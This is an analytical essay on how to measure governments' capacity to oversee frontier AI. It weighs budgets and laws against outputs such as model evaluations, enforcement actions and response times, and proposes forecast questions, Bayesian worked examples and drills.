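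None of them had nearly as strong an association as a general rating of government effectiveness, at −0.60, and that association held up after allowing for income. This suggests that a government's overall ability to carry out policy mattered more for this threat than the specific preparations it had in place. But the *Lancet* study also tested a government effectiveness rating and found no significant association with infections or with deaths among the infected, so this result is disputed too. The comparison is weak evidence about output indicators in general, because the index contains few of them and a measles vaccination campaign is quite unlike the response to a new virus.

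### What a high score could not show

The United States had the highest score in the world, but its age-adjusted mortality was only the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame a fragmented response: states chose different strategies, officials gave mixed messages, and early rules stopped laboratories from rolling out tests quickly. Some of these were choices by leaders, which an inventory of capacity would not have recorded. It would not have recorded the delay in testing either. That delay was closer to a failure to convert inputs into outputs, because the laboratories that had earned the country 98.2 points for detection existed and officials could not get them working in time.

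Abbey and colleagues concluded that future editions should try to include leadership. That would be difficult, since leaders change and nobody knows in advance how they will behave in a crisis. One case also cannot show that leadership was decisive. The United States had other disadvantages, including a risk environment that ranked 30th among the same 57 countries. A poor result in one well-equipped country also does not show that hospitals and laboratories are useless, because the same government might have done worse with fewer of them.

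### How much of this applies to AI

Analysts could easily repeat the mistake of spring 2020 with AI. If they test whether countries with better-funded AI offices have fewer AI incidents, funding will appear to make things worse, because an office that looks harder will find more incidents, just as Iceland found more infections. Epidemiologists could avoid this problem by counting excess deaths, since most rich countries register every death, whatever the cause. AI has no equivalent figure that would reveal unreported incidents, so a bad outcome measure may be much harder to replace.

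The comparison is weak in other respects. Studies of the index covered up to 189 countries, while only a few countries have an AI body that tests frontier models. All countries faced the same virus, though at different times, whereas an AI incident may affect only one agency in one country. AI developers, unlike a virus, can also hire lawyers and decide what to tell a regulator.

The findings about trust and government effectiveness are especially risky to apply to frontier AI. Controlling COVID-19 required millions of people to stay at home and get vaccinated, and hospitals, schools and local officials to work together. Governing frontier AI depends much more on a few dozen specialists and a handful of companies. A country could have an excellent team of evaluators even if its citizens distrust the state, or have no evaluators despite being well run.

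## Why scenarios and forecasts tend to use inputs

The pandemic index consisted mostly of plans and resources. If the tools for comparing countries on AI are similar, scenario writers and forecasters who take their numbers from them will use inputs even if they don't intend to. Sorting the indicators in these tools only partly supports this. Almost none are outputs, but more of them cover laws and strategies than money or staff.

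### What AI indices count

The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks 195 countries in its Government AI Readiness Index, the latest edition of which is by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026). Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 40 countries for several Chinese research institutes in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*. The policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), charts laws, spending and other government activity without giving countries a total score. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to measuring how competitive a country is in AI. The guide lists indicators from seven earlier frameworks for analysts to choose from.

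A simple coding rule separates the indicators:

- A *resource* is money, skills or compute that a government holds or spends, or a body or minister responsible for AI.
- A *document* is a law, strategy or policy. Indicators of this kind record whether it exists, how many there are or what it contains.
- An *output* is finished work by officials, such as an evaluation, a fine or an investigation.
- An *outcome* is a change in what developers or users of AI do as a result.

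Documents are a separate class because a law is an output of one public body and an input for another. Everything else, such as opinion surveys and general ratings of the courts, goes under "other".

| Instrument | Items sorted | Resources | Documents | Outputs, read generously | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 71 governance indicators | 4 | 32 | 3 | 32 |
| Stanford HAI | 29 numbered figures | 12 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
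| Zeng and colleagues | 21 indicators in six of the 17 dimensions | 0 | 7 | 0 | 14 |

None of these 121 items counts model evaluations, enforcement actions or incident investigations. Three of the six possible outputs are charts of the witnesses who spoke about AI at congressional hearings. The other three are joining an international committee on AI standards, taking part in standard-setting more generally, and keeping track of earlier efforts on AI. The item closest to an outcome is "transparency in use of AI systems", one of GAO's 32 other indicators. Someone else might sort several items differently, since GAO gives most of them only a short name.

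Stanford HAI's chapter uses five datasets on documents and three on resources. The document datasets cover national strategies, rules that keep data inside a country, laws in the G20 countries, laws in US states and US federal regulations. The chapter seems to favour resources because 11 of its 12 resource figures show spending from just two datasets, one American and one European. GAO lists about six indicators of government money under "economy" instead of "governance". Including them would raise its resource indicators from 4 to about 10, still far fewer than its 32 document indicators.

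Much public spending on AI has little to do with governing it. Stanford HAI puts US public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion. Grants made up $15.9 billion of this, mostly from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, and the Department of Defense accounted for 73 per cent of the rest. A scenario writer who used the total to measure the capacity to govern frontier AI would mostly be measuring research funding.

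The Readiness Index has 69 indicators in six pillars, and the pillars' definitions suggest a similar balance. "Policy capacity" covers a national vision, the resources behind it and international cooperation. "AI infrastructure" covers compute and data. "Governance" covers whether a government has clear principles and promotes them. One pillar includes service delivery, but this refers to online public services, not regulation. GAO took nine of its governance indicators from the index's previous edition. Three are documents, and the other six are ratings or scores for things such as regulatory quality and cybersecurity.

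The lack of enforcement data partly reflects what the indexes are for. *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (Portulans Institute, 2025) classes the Readiness Index as a measure of AI development and adoption, not of governance and responsibility. There is no particular reason to count fines when measuring how well governments can use AI. This explanation applies less well to the AGILE Index, which is about governance and has a pillar called "AI Governance Effectiveness". The indicators in that pillar include public trust in AI, internet use by older people and the number of research papers on AI governance, and a country could improve on all of these without its officials examining a model.

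These instruments are neither scenarios nor forecasts, so it is an inference that scenario writers and forecasters also favor inputs. The instruments are relevant because anyone who needs a ready-made score for a scenario axis, or a published number to settle a question, is likely to look in places like these. "Documents and resources" also describes what they tend to measure better than "inputs" does, unless every law counts as an input to its own enforcement.

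### How document counts mislead

In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked an executive order that had included reporting requirements for advanced models, and issued a new one to remove regulatory barriers. The new order added to the US total in Stanford HAI's count, which includes it among 58 federal AI regulations for 2025. But Zeng and colleagues lowered the US score because of the repeal, which was the main reason the country fell from first place to second.

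Counts of laws have similar problems. The United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 country in Stanford HAI's data, while China passed one. But China also governs AI through administrative rules, such as the compulsory labelling of AI-generated content that its regulators finalised in March 2025. A count can also include laws that nobody has to obey yet. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and then postponed its main compliance dates until mid-2026.

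The organizations that compile these figures acknowledge their limits. Stanford HAI describes its data on strategies as evidence of intent, not progress, and GAO warns that the number of laws passed does not show whether the laws achieved their purpose. GAO also recommends using compliance with laws and standards as a sign of responsible practice, yet none of its 71 indicators measures compliance. The likely reason is a shortage of data rather than a failure to recognize that compliance matters, since GAO took its indicators from existing frameworks.

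### Possible reasons for the preference

Governments have to publish laws so that people can follow them, and legislatures usually approve budgets every year, whereas UK AISI can choose which of its evaluations to release. This difference explains the use of laws in scenarios and forecasts better than it explains the use of budgets. One expert told GAO that complete data on government AI spending can be hard to find because a country may scatter the figures over several documents or not list AI separately. In Europe, many long-term contracts state only a maximum value, so Stanford HAI could measure what governments had committed but not what they had spent.

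Inputs also appeal because they seem easier to compare between countries with different legal powers. UK AISI cannot fine anyone, but like every public body it has a budget. This appeal grows with the number of countries an index covers. In a table of 195 countries, the number of frontier models tested would be zero for almost all of them, so it could not distinguish most countries from one another.

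Indicators based on documents can fail to distinguish between countries. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index have published a national AI strategy, so they all score 100 on the indicator for having one. Comparing laws also requires some debatable decisions. The index gives 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force and 50 for a published draft. South Korea also received 50, although it had already passed its law, because the law was not yet in force. Spending is not always comparable either. Stanford HAI presents American and European spending separately because the data differ too much.

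Forecasters may also like money and staff because they expect both to change smoothly. Some large totals do. Stanford HAI's cumulative figures imply that US public spending on AI rose every year from about $0.8 billion in 2019 to $5.9 billion in 2024. The much smaller European total was less regular. New commitments more than tripled from about $0.23 billion in 2020 to $0.73 billion in 2021, then fell to $0.40 billion in 2022. A single AI office's budget is smaller still, so one decision by a minister can double it, though enforcement is even more irregular, as Luxembourg's privacy fines showed.

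Forecast questions need answers that outsiders can check, which favours things that are easy to count. These can be outputs as well as inputs, so the need for checkable answers explains less of the preference for inputs than it seems to. For example, whether the Commission fined a developer in 2027 would be easier to settle than the size of the AI Office's safety unit, on which press reports differed. Outsiders have much more trouble checking quality, such as whether an evaluation was thorough.

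A worked example from GAO shows how gaps in data can lead analysts to replace a count of qualified people with a measure of effort. The hypothetical analysts want to know how many professionals hold certificates in AI standards. Because the data are scattered and incomplete, they consider instead measuring how much governments do to train public employees in responsible AI. GAO recommends checking such substitutes where possible. Its example is job advertisements, which can overstate demand because some companies advertise posts they do not intend to fill soon.

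Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in the past. The Commission's four months of enforcement provide no useful base rate for fines. This justifies caution in forecasting enforcement, but it does not explain why anyone would ignore evaluations, which UK AISI has carried out since early 2024.

Finally, a scenario axis runs from low to high, so it needs a single measure, and a budget is already one number. An analyst who prefers to use several outputs has to combine them, and the choice of method can change the result. GAO explains that some methods allow strength on one indicator to make up for weakness on another, while others require a minimum on each. An office that tests models well but has no power to act on the results could be placed at either end of the axis, depending on the method.

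Zeng and colleagues sort countries into four types, which is close to a scenario grid. One type is "governance shortfallers", such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, where they think AI development has outpaced governance instruments. Those instruments include strategies and laws, so a country could move towards a better category by passing a law, even if nobody enforces it.

The evidence for all these explanations is indirect, because it concerns what data writers had available, not why they chose it. Wide coverage and compulsory publication fit the sorting results best, since both favour documents even more than they favour budgets. The claim that inputs change smoothly has the weakest support.

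### When an input really comes first

Scenarios and forecasts also have good reasons to use inputs. An office needs staff before it can test models, so a change in staffing may be an early sign of a change in testing. Governments also control inputs more directly than outputs. A minister can decide to hire 50 engineers but cannot ensure that they find a dangerous capability. A scenario meant to help the minister choose a budget therefore has to include the budget.

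Inputs are also easier to project over ten years. Suppose a scenario writer thinks that an AI office will have 100 to 400 evaluators in 2036, and that one evaluation will take 6 to 60 person-months. The office could then complete anything from 20 evaluations a year (100 × 12 ÷ 60) to 800 (400 × 12 ÷ 6). The estimate of staff varies by a factor of 4, and the estimate of evaluations completed by a factor of 40. It is reasonable to use staff numbers as the scenario's axis, but a scenario in which the government catches a dangerous model in time also depends on how many evaluations the office completes. The writer should state how much work the staff are assumed to do, and ideally include one future in which a well-funded office achieves little.

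A leading indicator changes before the thing an analyst wants to predict, and a lagging indicator changes after it. GAO makes a related distinction between "drivers", which cause or enable a result, and "signals", which show progress towards it. This second distinction is about cause rather than timing. A job advertisement, for example, may be a leading indicator of an office's growth without causing it.

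An input is a leading indicator of an output only if a shortage of that input is holding the work back and the delay between the two is fairly predictable. A forecaster who expected results within months of the EU AI Office advertising for a lead scientific adviser would have been wrong, because the search was long.

Some inputs rise because something has already gone wrong, as with the SEC's funding after Enron and Australia's planned AI regulator after the Medicare breach. Such an increase is a lagging indicator of failure. It may later become a leading indicator of better work, but new money doesn't prove that the ability already exists.

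With enough years of data, an analyst could compare each change in staff with changes in evaluations one and two years later, and do the reverse. If evaluations usually rise first, the government may be rewarding success by hiring more people. UK AISI's record is too short for this test to be very informative yet.

Outputs can also be leading indicators, so a forecaster who wants one does not have to use an input. For example, a formal investigation by the Commission would be an early sign of a possible fine.

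### Choosing questions by what their answers would change

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed conditional trees to identify useful questions. A tree starts with a distant event that matters and branches into earlier events that might change people's forecasts of it. The method ranks questions by how much their answers would change the forecast, so a question that is easy to settle but irrelevant gets a low rank.

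In a simple version of the calculation, forecasters estimate how likely a "yes" is, and what they would then believe about the distant event after each answer. The expected change is

change = Pr(yes) × |forecast after yes − forecast now| + Pr(no) × |forecast after no − forecast now|

Suppose the distant event is the Commission getting a large developer to delay or alter a model's release by the end of 2030, and forecasters now give it a 30 per cent chance. The table uses invented probabilities for three questions about what will happen by the end of 2027.

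| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the safety unit have at least 60 staff? | 60% | 32% | 27% | 2.4 points |
| Will the Commission announce a completed evaluation under Article 92? | 25% | 54% | 22% | 12 points |
| Will the Commission fine a developer of a general-purpose model? | 2% | 79% | 29% | About 2 points |

The evaluation question is five times as informative as the staffing question. The fine would be by far the most dramatic news, but it is so unlikely by 2027 that asking about it is slightly less informative than asking about staff. Replacing every input with the most impressive output is therefore a mistake. A question is useful when its answer is uncertain and would change people's minds.

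The ranking depends on the forecasters' beliefs. If they wrongly think that an evaluation shows willingness to confront developers, the method will rank the evaluation question too highly. The method can identify which question would be most useful to those forecasters, but it cannot establish that evaluations predict the later event.

#### Rewriting a budget question

Suppose a question writer starts with "Will UK AISI's budget exceed £100 million in the 2027–28 financial year?" The answer will be a matter of record, provided that the government publishes the figure, but it will not show whether the institute is keeping up with new models. An output version could be: "Will UK AISI publish test results for at least half of the leading models released in 2027, within 30 days of each release?" It needs detailed resolution criteria:

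- **Models:** Count every model that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI releases in 2027 and describes at launch as its most capable so far. A new version number makes a new model. The release date is the first day on which any adult in Britain can use the model, free or for a fee. Models open only to selected customers do not count.
- **Results:** Accept a report on the institute's website, or a section of the developer's safety report that credits the institute. It must name the model and give at least one numerical result and the number of attempts behind it. Joint reports with CAISI count, and a report on several models counts once for each.
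- **Timing:** Use the publication date on the page. If it has none, use the date of the earliest copy in a public web archive. Results published before the release also count.
- **Changes to the institute:** If the government renames or merges the institute, count the work of the body that takes over its testing.
- **Too few models:** Cancel the question if fewer than four models qualify.
- **Settlement:** On 1 March 2028, two people who have made no forecast on the question check the models and reports separately. A third settles any disagreement. The answer is "yes" if the share is 50 per cent or more, and a model without a qualifying report counts as untested.

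These rules set a denominator and a deadline, and they don't count a bare announcement that the institute has "evaluated" a model. They also take far longer to write and apply than those for a budget question, which is probably another reason people ask about budgets. Forecasters would have some history to use, since by late October 2026 the institute had posted results for three models from these companies.

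A "no" could still mean that the institute had tested the models and kept the results secret. A second question could be whether the government will tell Parliament, by the same date, how many models the institute tested in 2027. If the first answer were "no" and the second "yes", forecasters could use that number to judge whether testing or only publication had fallen short.

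## Combining inputs and outputs in one estimate

An analyst who has a budget figure, an evaluation count and an incident record for one government has to decide how much each should change the estimate of its capacity. Hanson and Sigman could treat capacity as a latent variable because they had 94,135 data points from which to estimate how informative each indicator was. There is far too little data on frontier AI to do that, so analysts have to rely on judgement. They can still reason carefully if they write their judgements down as probabilities and estimate capacity for one task at a time.

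### Naming the task

Suppose the task is to find a dangerous fault in a released model and get it corrected within 30 days. The fault might be a trick that lets any user obtain working attack code. The clock starts when the developer releases the model and stops when government testers can no longer reproduce the fault. The task excludes open-weight models because corrections do not reach downloaded copies.

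The latent variable is the chance that the state would succeed if such a fault appeared tomorrow and the government wanted it corrected. For simplicity, capacity is "high" if that chance is at least 50 per cent and "low" otherwise.

An analyst can't tell which indicators are relevant until they have named a task. The power to fine a developer does little to help a government find a fault but may be decisive in getting it corrected. If the task were to recover a stolen model from criminals, the police and intelligence services would matter more than fines or evaluations. Hanson and Sigman ask, "The capacity to do what?" They cite earlier work that used the plural "state capacities" because a state can be strong in one policy area and weak in another. An analyst who collects indicators before naming a task will tend to include whatever has data, and "capacity" will then mean whatever those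 data measure.

Hanson and Sigman also give a reason against using narrow tasks. Measures of many separate functions may reflect what politicians chose to prioritise rather than what the state is able to do, so Hanson and Sigman preferred a few core functions, such as defence and raising revenue. Assuming that the government wants the fault corrected removes this problem from the definition, but the evidence still does not separate will from ability. A budget rise, for example, is a sign of both.

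### A worked estimate

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country's capacity is high. The analyst then learns that the country's AI office received a large budget increase, promptly completed an investigation that ended in a corrective order, and fined nobody in its first year. The analyst estimates how likely each signal would be in a high-capacity country and in a low-capacity one.

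| Signal | Probability if capacity is high | Probability if capacity is low | Chance of high capacity, given this signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large budget rise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Prompt investigation ending in a corrective order | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| No fine in the first year | 0.7 | 0.9 | 44% |

An example with 200 imaginary countries, 100 with high capacity and 100 with low, shows how the last column works. A large budget rise happens in 70 of the high-capacity countries and 50 of the low-capacity ones. If the analyst knows only that a country is one of these 120, the chance that its capacity is high is 70 ÷ 120, or 58 per cent. The budget rise is weak evidence because low-capacity governments often raise budgets too.

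A prompt investigation happens in 40 high-capacity countries and only 10 low-capacity ones, so 80 per cent (40 ÷ 50) of the countries where it happens have high capacity. It is much stronger evidence because a weak office would rarely manage it.

To combine these two signals, the analyst could assume that they are independent within each group, meaning that a budget rise makes an investigation neither more nor less likely. Then 28 of the 40 high-capacity countries with an investigation (70 per cent) would also have had a budget rise, as would 5 of the 10 low-capacity ones (50 per cent). The chance that a country with both signals has high capacity would be 28 ÷ 33, or 85 per cent.

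The lack of a fine is slight evidence of low capacity. It occurs in 70 high-capacity countries and 90 low-capacity ones, so 44 per cent of the countries without a fine have high capacity. If it were also independent of the other two signals, all three together would give an 81 per cent probability of high capacity.

These results are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. If the probability that a low-capacity office completes such an investigation were 0.25 instead of 0.1, the investigation alone would give 62 per cent instead of 80. Analysts should therefore publish their probabilities with the answer, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

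### When one signal helps to cause another

The budget and the investigation are not really independent, because the new money may have paid for the investigators. Two versions of the 200 countries show how much this matters. Both keep the earlier totals of 70 and 50 countries with a budget rise and 40 and 10 with an investigation.

| What extra money does | High-capacity countries with both signals | Low-capacity countries with both signals | Chance of high capacity, given both |
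|---|---|---|---|
| Does not affect investigations | 28 | 5 | 85% |
| Helps both kinds of office to investigate | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Helps only capable offices to investigate | 36 | 5 | 88% |

Suppose money helps both strong and weak offices, so that 8 of the 10 investigations in low-capacity countries follow a budget rise. A well-funded investigation is then weaker evidence of capacity, because a weak office might have completed it by hiring outside lawyers. The combined estimate is 80 per cent, the same as the estimate from the investigation alone, so the budget adds no information. An analyst who reported 85 per cent would have counted some of the evidence twice.

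But dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If a weak office lacks skill or access to models, extra money will not help it, as in the bottleneck model. Only capable offices then turn a budget rise into an investigation, and seeing both raises the estimate to 88 per cent. Nobody has the data to say which version is more accurate for AI, so a range of 80 to 88 per cent would be better than a single figure.

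Fines and compliance with corrective orders are not independent indicators. Once a developer has obeyed a corrective order, even a strong regulator has little reason to fine it, so the lack of a fine should hardly lower the estimate of the state's capacity.

If the budget rose but no investigation followed, the analyst's estimate would be 43 to 48 per cent, slightly below the starting point. More money is therefore weak evidence of capacity when it arrives, but weak evidence against it if no work follows.

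### Demonstrated ability under test

An office's budget shows what it could spend, and its record shows how it handled the cases it chose or happened to get. Testing the office provides a third kind of evidence. Someone outside the office sets the task and the date, and ideally knows the right answer. The test can be an unannounced drill, a timed request, or a repeat evaluation in which a second body checks the office's work. Because the tester decides how many faults there are to find, the tester can calculate the share that the office found and can give every office a task of the same difficulty.

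#### Checking British cyber defences

British government departments received £1.3 billion for cyber security and ageing IT systems in the 2021 Spending Review. They rated their own security every year, without independent checks. From these ratings, the Cabinet Office's security group estimated in 2022 that 25 per cent of government organisations met its minimum standards.

In April 2023 the group introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which outside reviewers check departments' assessments of their most important systems. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that departments assessed 72 systems in the first year and reviewers checked 58 of them. The reviewers found significant gaps in basics such as tracking equipment, monitoring it for attacks and planning how to respond. The group told ministers that the risk was extremely high, and the National Audit Office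 concluded that the government was less resilient than it had estimated.

The £1.3 billion figure could not have shown this, partly because departments had not spent all of it on security work. Some had greatly reduced their security programmes to pay for other priorities. In 2023–24 a third of central government's cyber security roles were vacant or filled by temporary staff, and in several departments more than half were vacant. Computer Weekly reported that an official later told MPs the government had probably been "unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment". According to the UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, GovAssure gave the government its first objective picture of resilience across its systems.

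GovAssure is a fairly lenient repeat evaluation. According to *Government cyber resilience*, departments chose which systems to submit, and the reviewers examined the departments' evidence. The scheme also left out old systems, which the auditors thought were probably less secure. Departments had at least 228 of them. A surprise test of all systems might well have found worse security. But GovAssure used a different standard from the earlier ratings, so the independent checks may not explain all of the change in the government's estimate.

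#### Repeat inspections of nursing homes

Measured error rates are available for state inspections of American nursing homes. State inspectors visit every home that receives federal health funding, and federal inspectors revisit some of the homes soon afterwards to see what the state missed. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) analysed 976 of these repeat inspections from 2002 to 2007. In about 15 per cent of them, the state had missed at least one serious fault, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. In about 70 per cent, it had missed at least one less serious fault.

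Nine states missed serious faults in at least a quarter of the repeat inspections, while seven missed none. Federal inspectors also watched state teams at work, and six of the nine were rated below average at investigating and at drawing conclusions from what they found. A state could have completed every inspection on time and still missed serious faults.

The number of recorded faults could also mislead. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) looked at five large states where recorded serious faults had fallen significantly. In 8 to 33 per cent of their repeat inspections in those states, federal inspectors found serious faults that state inspectors had missed, so poor inspection may explain some of the apparent improvement in care.

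These percentages do not apply to all state inspections, because the repeat inspections were not a representative sample. Also, some of the faults may have appeared between the two visits. AI bodies could avoid this second problem by repeating one another's evaluations on the same version of a model.

#### Surprise requests

Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) sent ten misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries and timed their return, without telling the postal services that it was a test. Their paper, *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, found that postal staff, equipment and technology explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in performance between countries. Countries that recruited officials on merit did better, but higher public sector pay had no significant effect. This is one of the few direct comparisons between inputs and tested performance, although returning a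 letter is much simpler than examining an AI model.

Speed and completion also gave different results. In the country data from Chong and colleagues, Britain and Ireland each returned nine of their ten letters, but Ireland returned seven within 90 days and Britain only two.

White (2016), a health physicist at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote that auditors posing as a company had tested nuclear regulators and obtained a licence for radioactive materials in one of three attempts. Three attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a count of licences processed would have included that failure as a success.

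#### What a test of an AI body might look like

Governments have mostly rehearsed AI incidents through discussion. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies. The four-hour simulation involved more than 50 experts, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

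The research organisation RAND has run many similar games. In seven of them, players acting as policymakers faced a foreign campaign that exploited public anger about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players, who included former federal officials, struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a response quickly enough to be useful. The games help identify difficult decisions, but they do not measure how quickly a real agency would act.

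On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices include running drills (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*) and notifying the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). But they are meant mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, so they do not show whether a notified agency would act.

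A drill of the whole 30-day task could start with a developer planting a harmless fault in a hosted test model. If the government's evaluators did not find it on their own, an outside researcher could report it through the ordinary public channel. The organisers would record how long a specialist took to see the report, evaluators to confirm the fault, and lawyers to draft a corrective order. Such a drill could have found the unwatched inbox at Services Australia before a real warning sat there for almost 36 hours.

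A developer that has agreed to take part in a drill will not resist the order as an unwilling developer might, and an office that expects a drill every spring can prepare for it. Organisers could vary the date and the type of fault, but only a real case would show how the office handles a company that resists.

Even so, a drill can be more informative than a record of investigations because a failure is also good evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a high-capacity office passes with probability 0.8 and a low-capacity one with probability 0.2. If the chance of high capacity starts at 50 per cent, a pass raises it to 80 per cent, as the investigation did. A failure lowers it to 20 per cent, whereas a year without an investigation would lower it only to 40 per cent, since even a capable office may have had nothing to investigate.

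### One score or several

Suppose an index ranks Eastmere, an invented country with excellent, fast evaluators and almost no legal power over developers. The table gives scores out of 100 for Eastmere and two neighbours, Tarn and Holm, on three parts of the 30-day task.

| | Finding faults | Getting them corrected | Speed | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere | 95 | 10 | 90 | 65 | 44 | 10 |
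| Tarn | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| Holm | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Eastmere's rank | | | | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

Eastmere ranks first, second or last depending on how its three scores are combined. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, a training course from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that an ordinary average lets a strength in one component fully make up for a weakness in another. In such an average, Eastmere's skilled evaluators offset its lack of legal power. With the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three scores, a strength only partly offsets a weakness. The weakest-link method uses only the lowest score.

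An average suits the 30-day task badly, because finding a fault is of little use if nobody corrects it. The weakest link seems to fit better, but under it Eastmere could lose most of its evaluators and still score 10. If each score were the chance of completing that part, and the parts were independent, the chance of completing the whole task would be the product of the scores. That is about 9 per cent for Eastmere (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90), 17 per cent for Tarn and 6 per cent for Holm. The geometric mean always ranks countries in the same order as this product, so it would be the best of the three methods here.

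However, index scores are rarely real probabilities, and no formula can correct for a score that measures the wrong thing. Eastmere's score of 10, for example, might mean only that it has few legal powers, while developers there voluntarily correct half the faults it reports. Its chance of success would then be about 43 per cent, by far the highest of the three.

The alternative is to publish the separate scores as a profile. Eastmere's profile shows that it needs legal powers or better agreements with developers, and that more evaluators would hardly help. The World Bank unit that set criteria for indicators complained that composite scores often mix unlike concepts and give governments little idea of what to change. The OECD considers narrowly defined composites the best way to summarise some kinds of information, but acknowledges that users often misread them because they cannot see how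 the scores were produced.

A writer can place each country on a scenario axis by its estimated chance of completing the named task and print the country's profile beside it. Readers can then see whether two countries at 40 per cent have the same weakness.

### Four indicators for a scenario axis

For the 30-day task, a scenario writer could manage with four indicators.

| Indicator | Source | Update | Known failure |
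|---|---|---|---|
| **Input:** money committed to model testing and enforcement | Agency accounts and budget documents | Yearly | Does not show what the money achieved |
| **Conversion:** share of funded technical posts filled by permanent staff | Staffing returns, audits, answers to parliament | Every six months | Rises if an office hires weaker candidates or abolishes empty posts |
| **Output:** leading models tested within 30 days of release, divided by all leading models released | Published test results and developers' launch announcements | Quarterly | Leaves out secret tests and counts a shallow test as equal to a thorough one |
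| **Response time:** median days from the first warning to a correction confirmed by retesting | Incident records and drill reports | After each serious incident or drill, and at least yearly | Leaves out faults that nobody reported |

The staffing measure covers only one part of conversion, the step from money to people. It is still useful because auditors can check it and it can change quickly. For example, the Cabinet Office's cyber directorate cut its vacancy rate from 32 per cent when it was set up in November 2022 to about 12 per cent by May 2024 (*Government cyber resilience*), an improvement that would not have appeared in a budget.

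Measuring response time requires a rule for counting unfinished cases. Suppose developers corrected two faults after 10 and 20 days, while three others remain uncorrected after 60, 90 and 120 days. The median for the corrected faults is 15 days, which makes the government look fast. Including the open cases at their current age raises the median to 60 days, and the true figure can only be higher. Chong and colleagues similarly counted letters that had not come back as returned on the last day of their study.

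The four indicators should not count equally. A writer might place a country in the upper half of the axis only if it tests at least half of the leading models on time *and* has a median response time of 30 days or less. The writer could then use money and filled posts to judge which way the country is likely to move, if they are leading indicators of its work. If money and filled posts alone could place a country in the upper half, the axis would go back to measuring inputs.

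Some countries will have no measured response time because they have had neither a serious incident nor a drill. Norland, with 300 technical staff and no cases, is one of them. A writer should show its position as a wide range instead of a point, and one drill would narrow that range more than another budget figure could.
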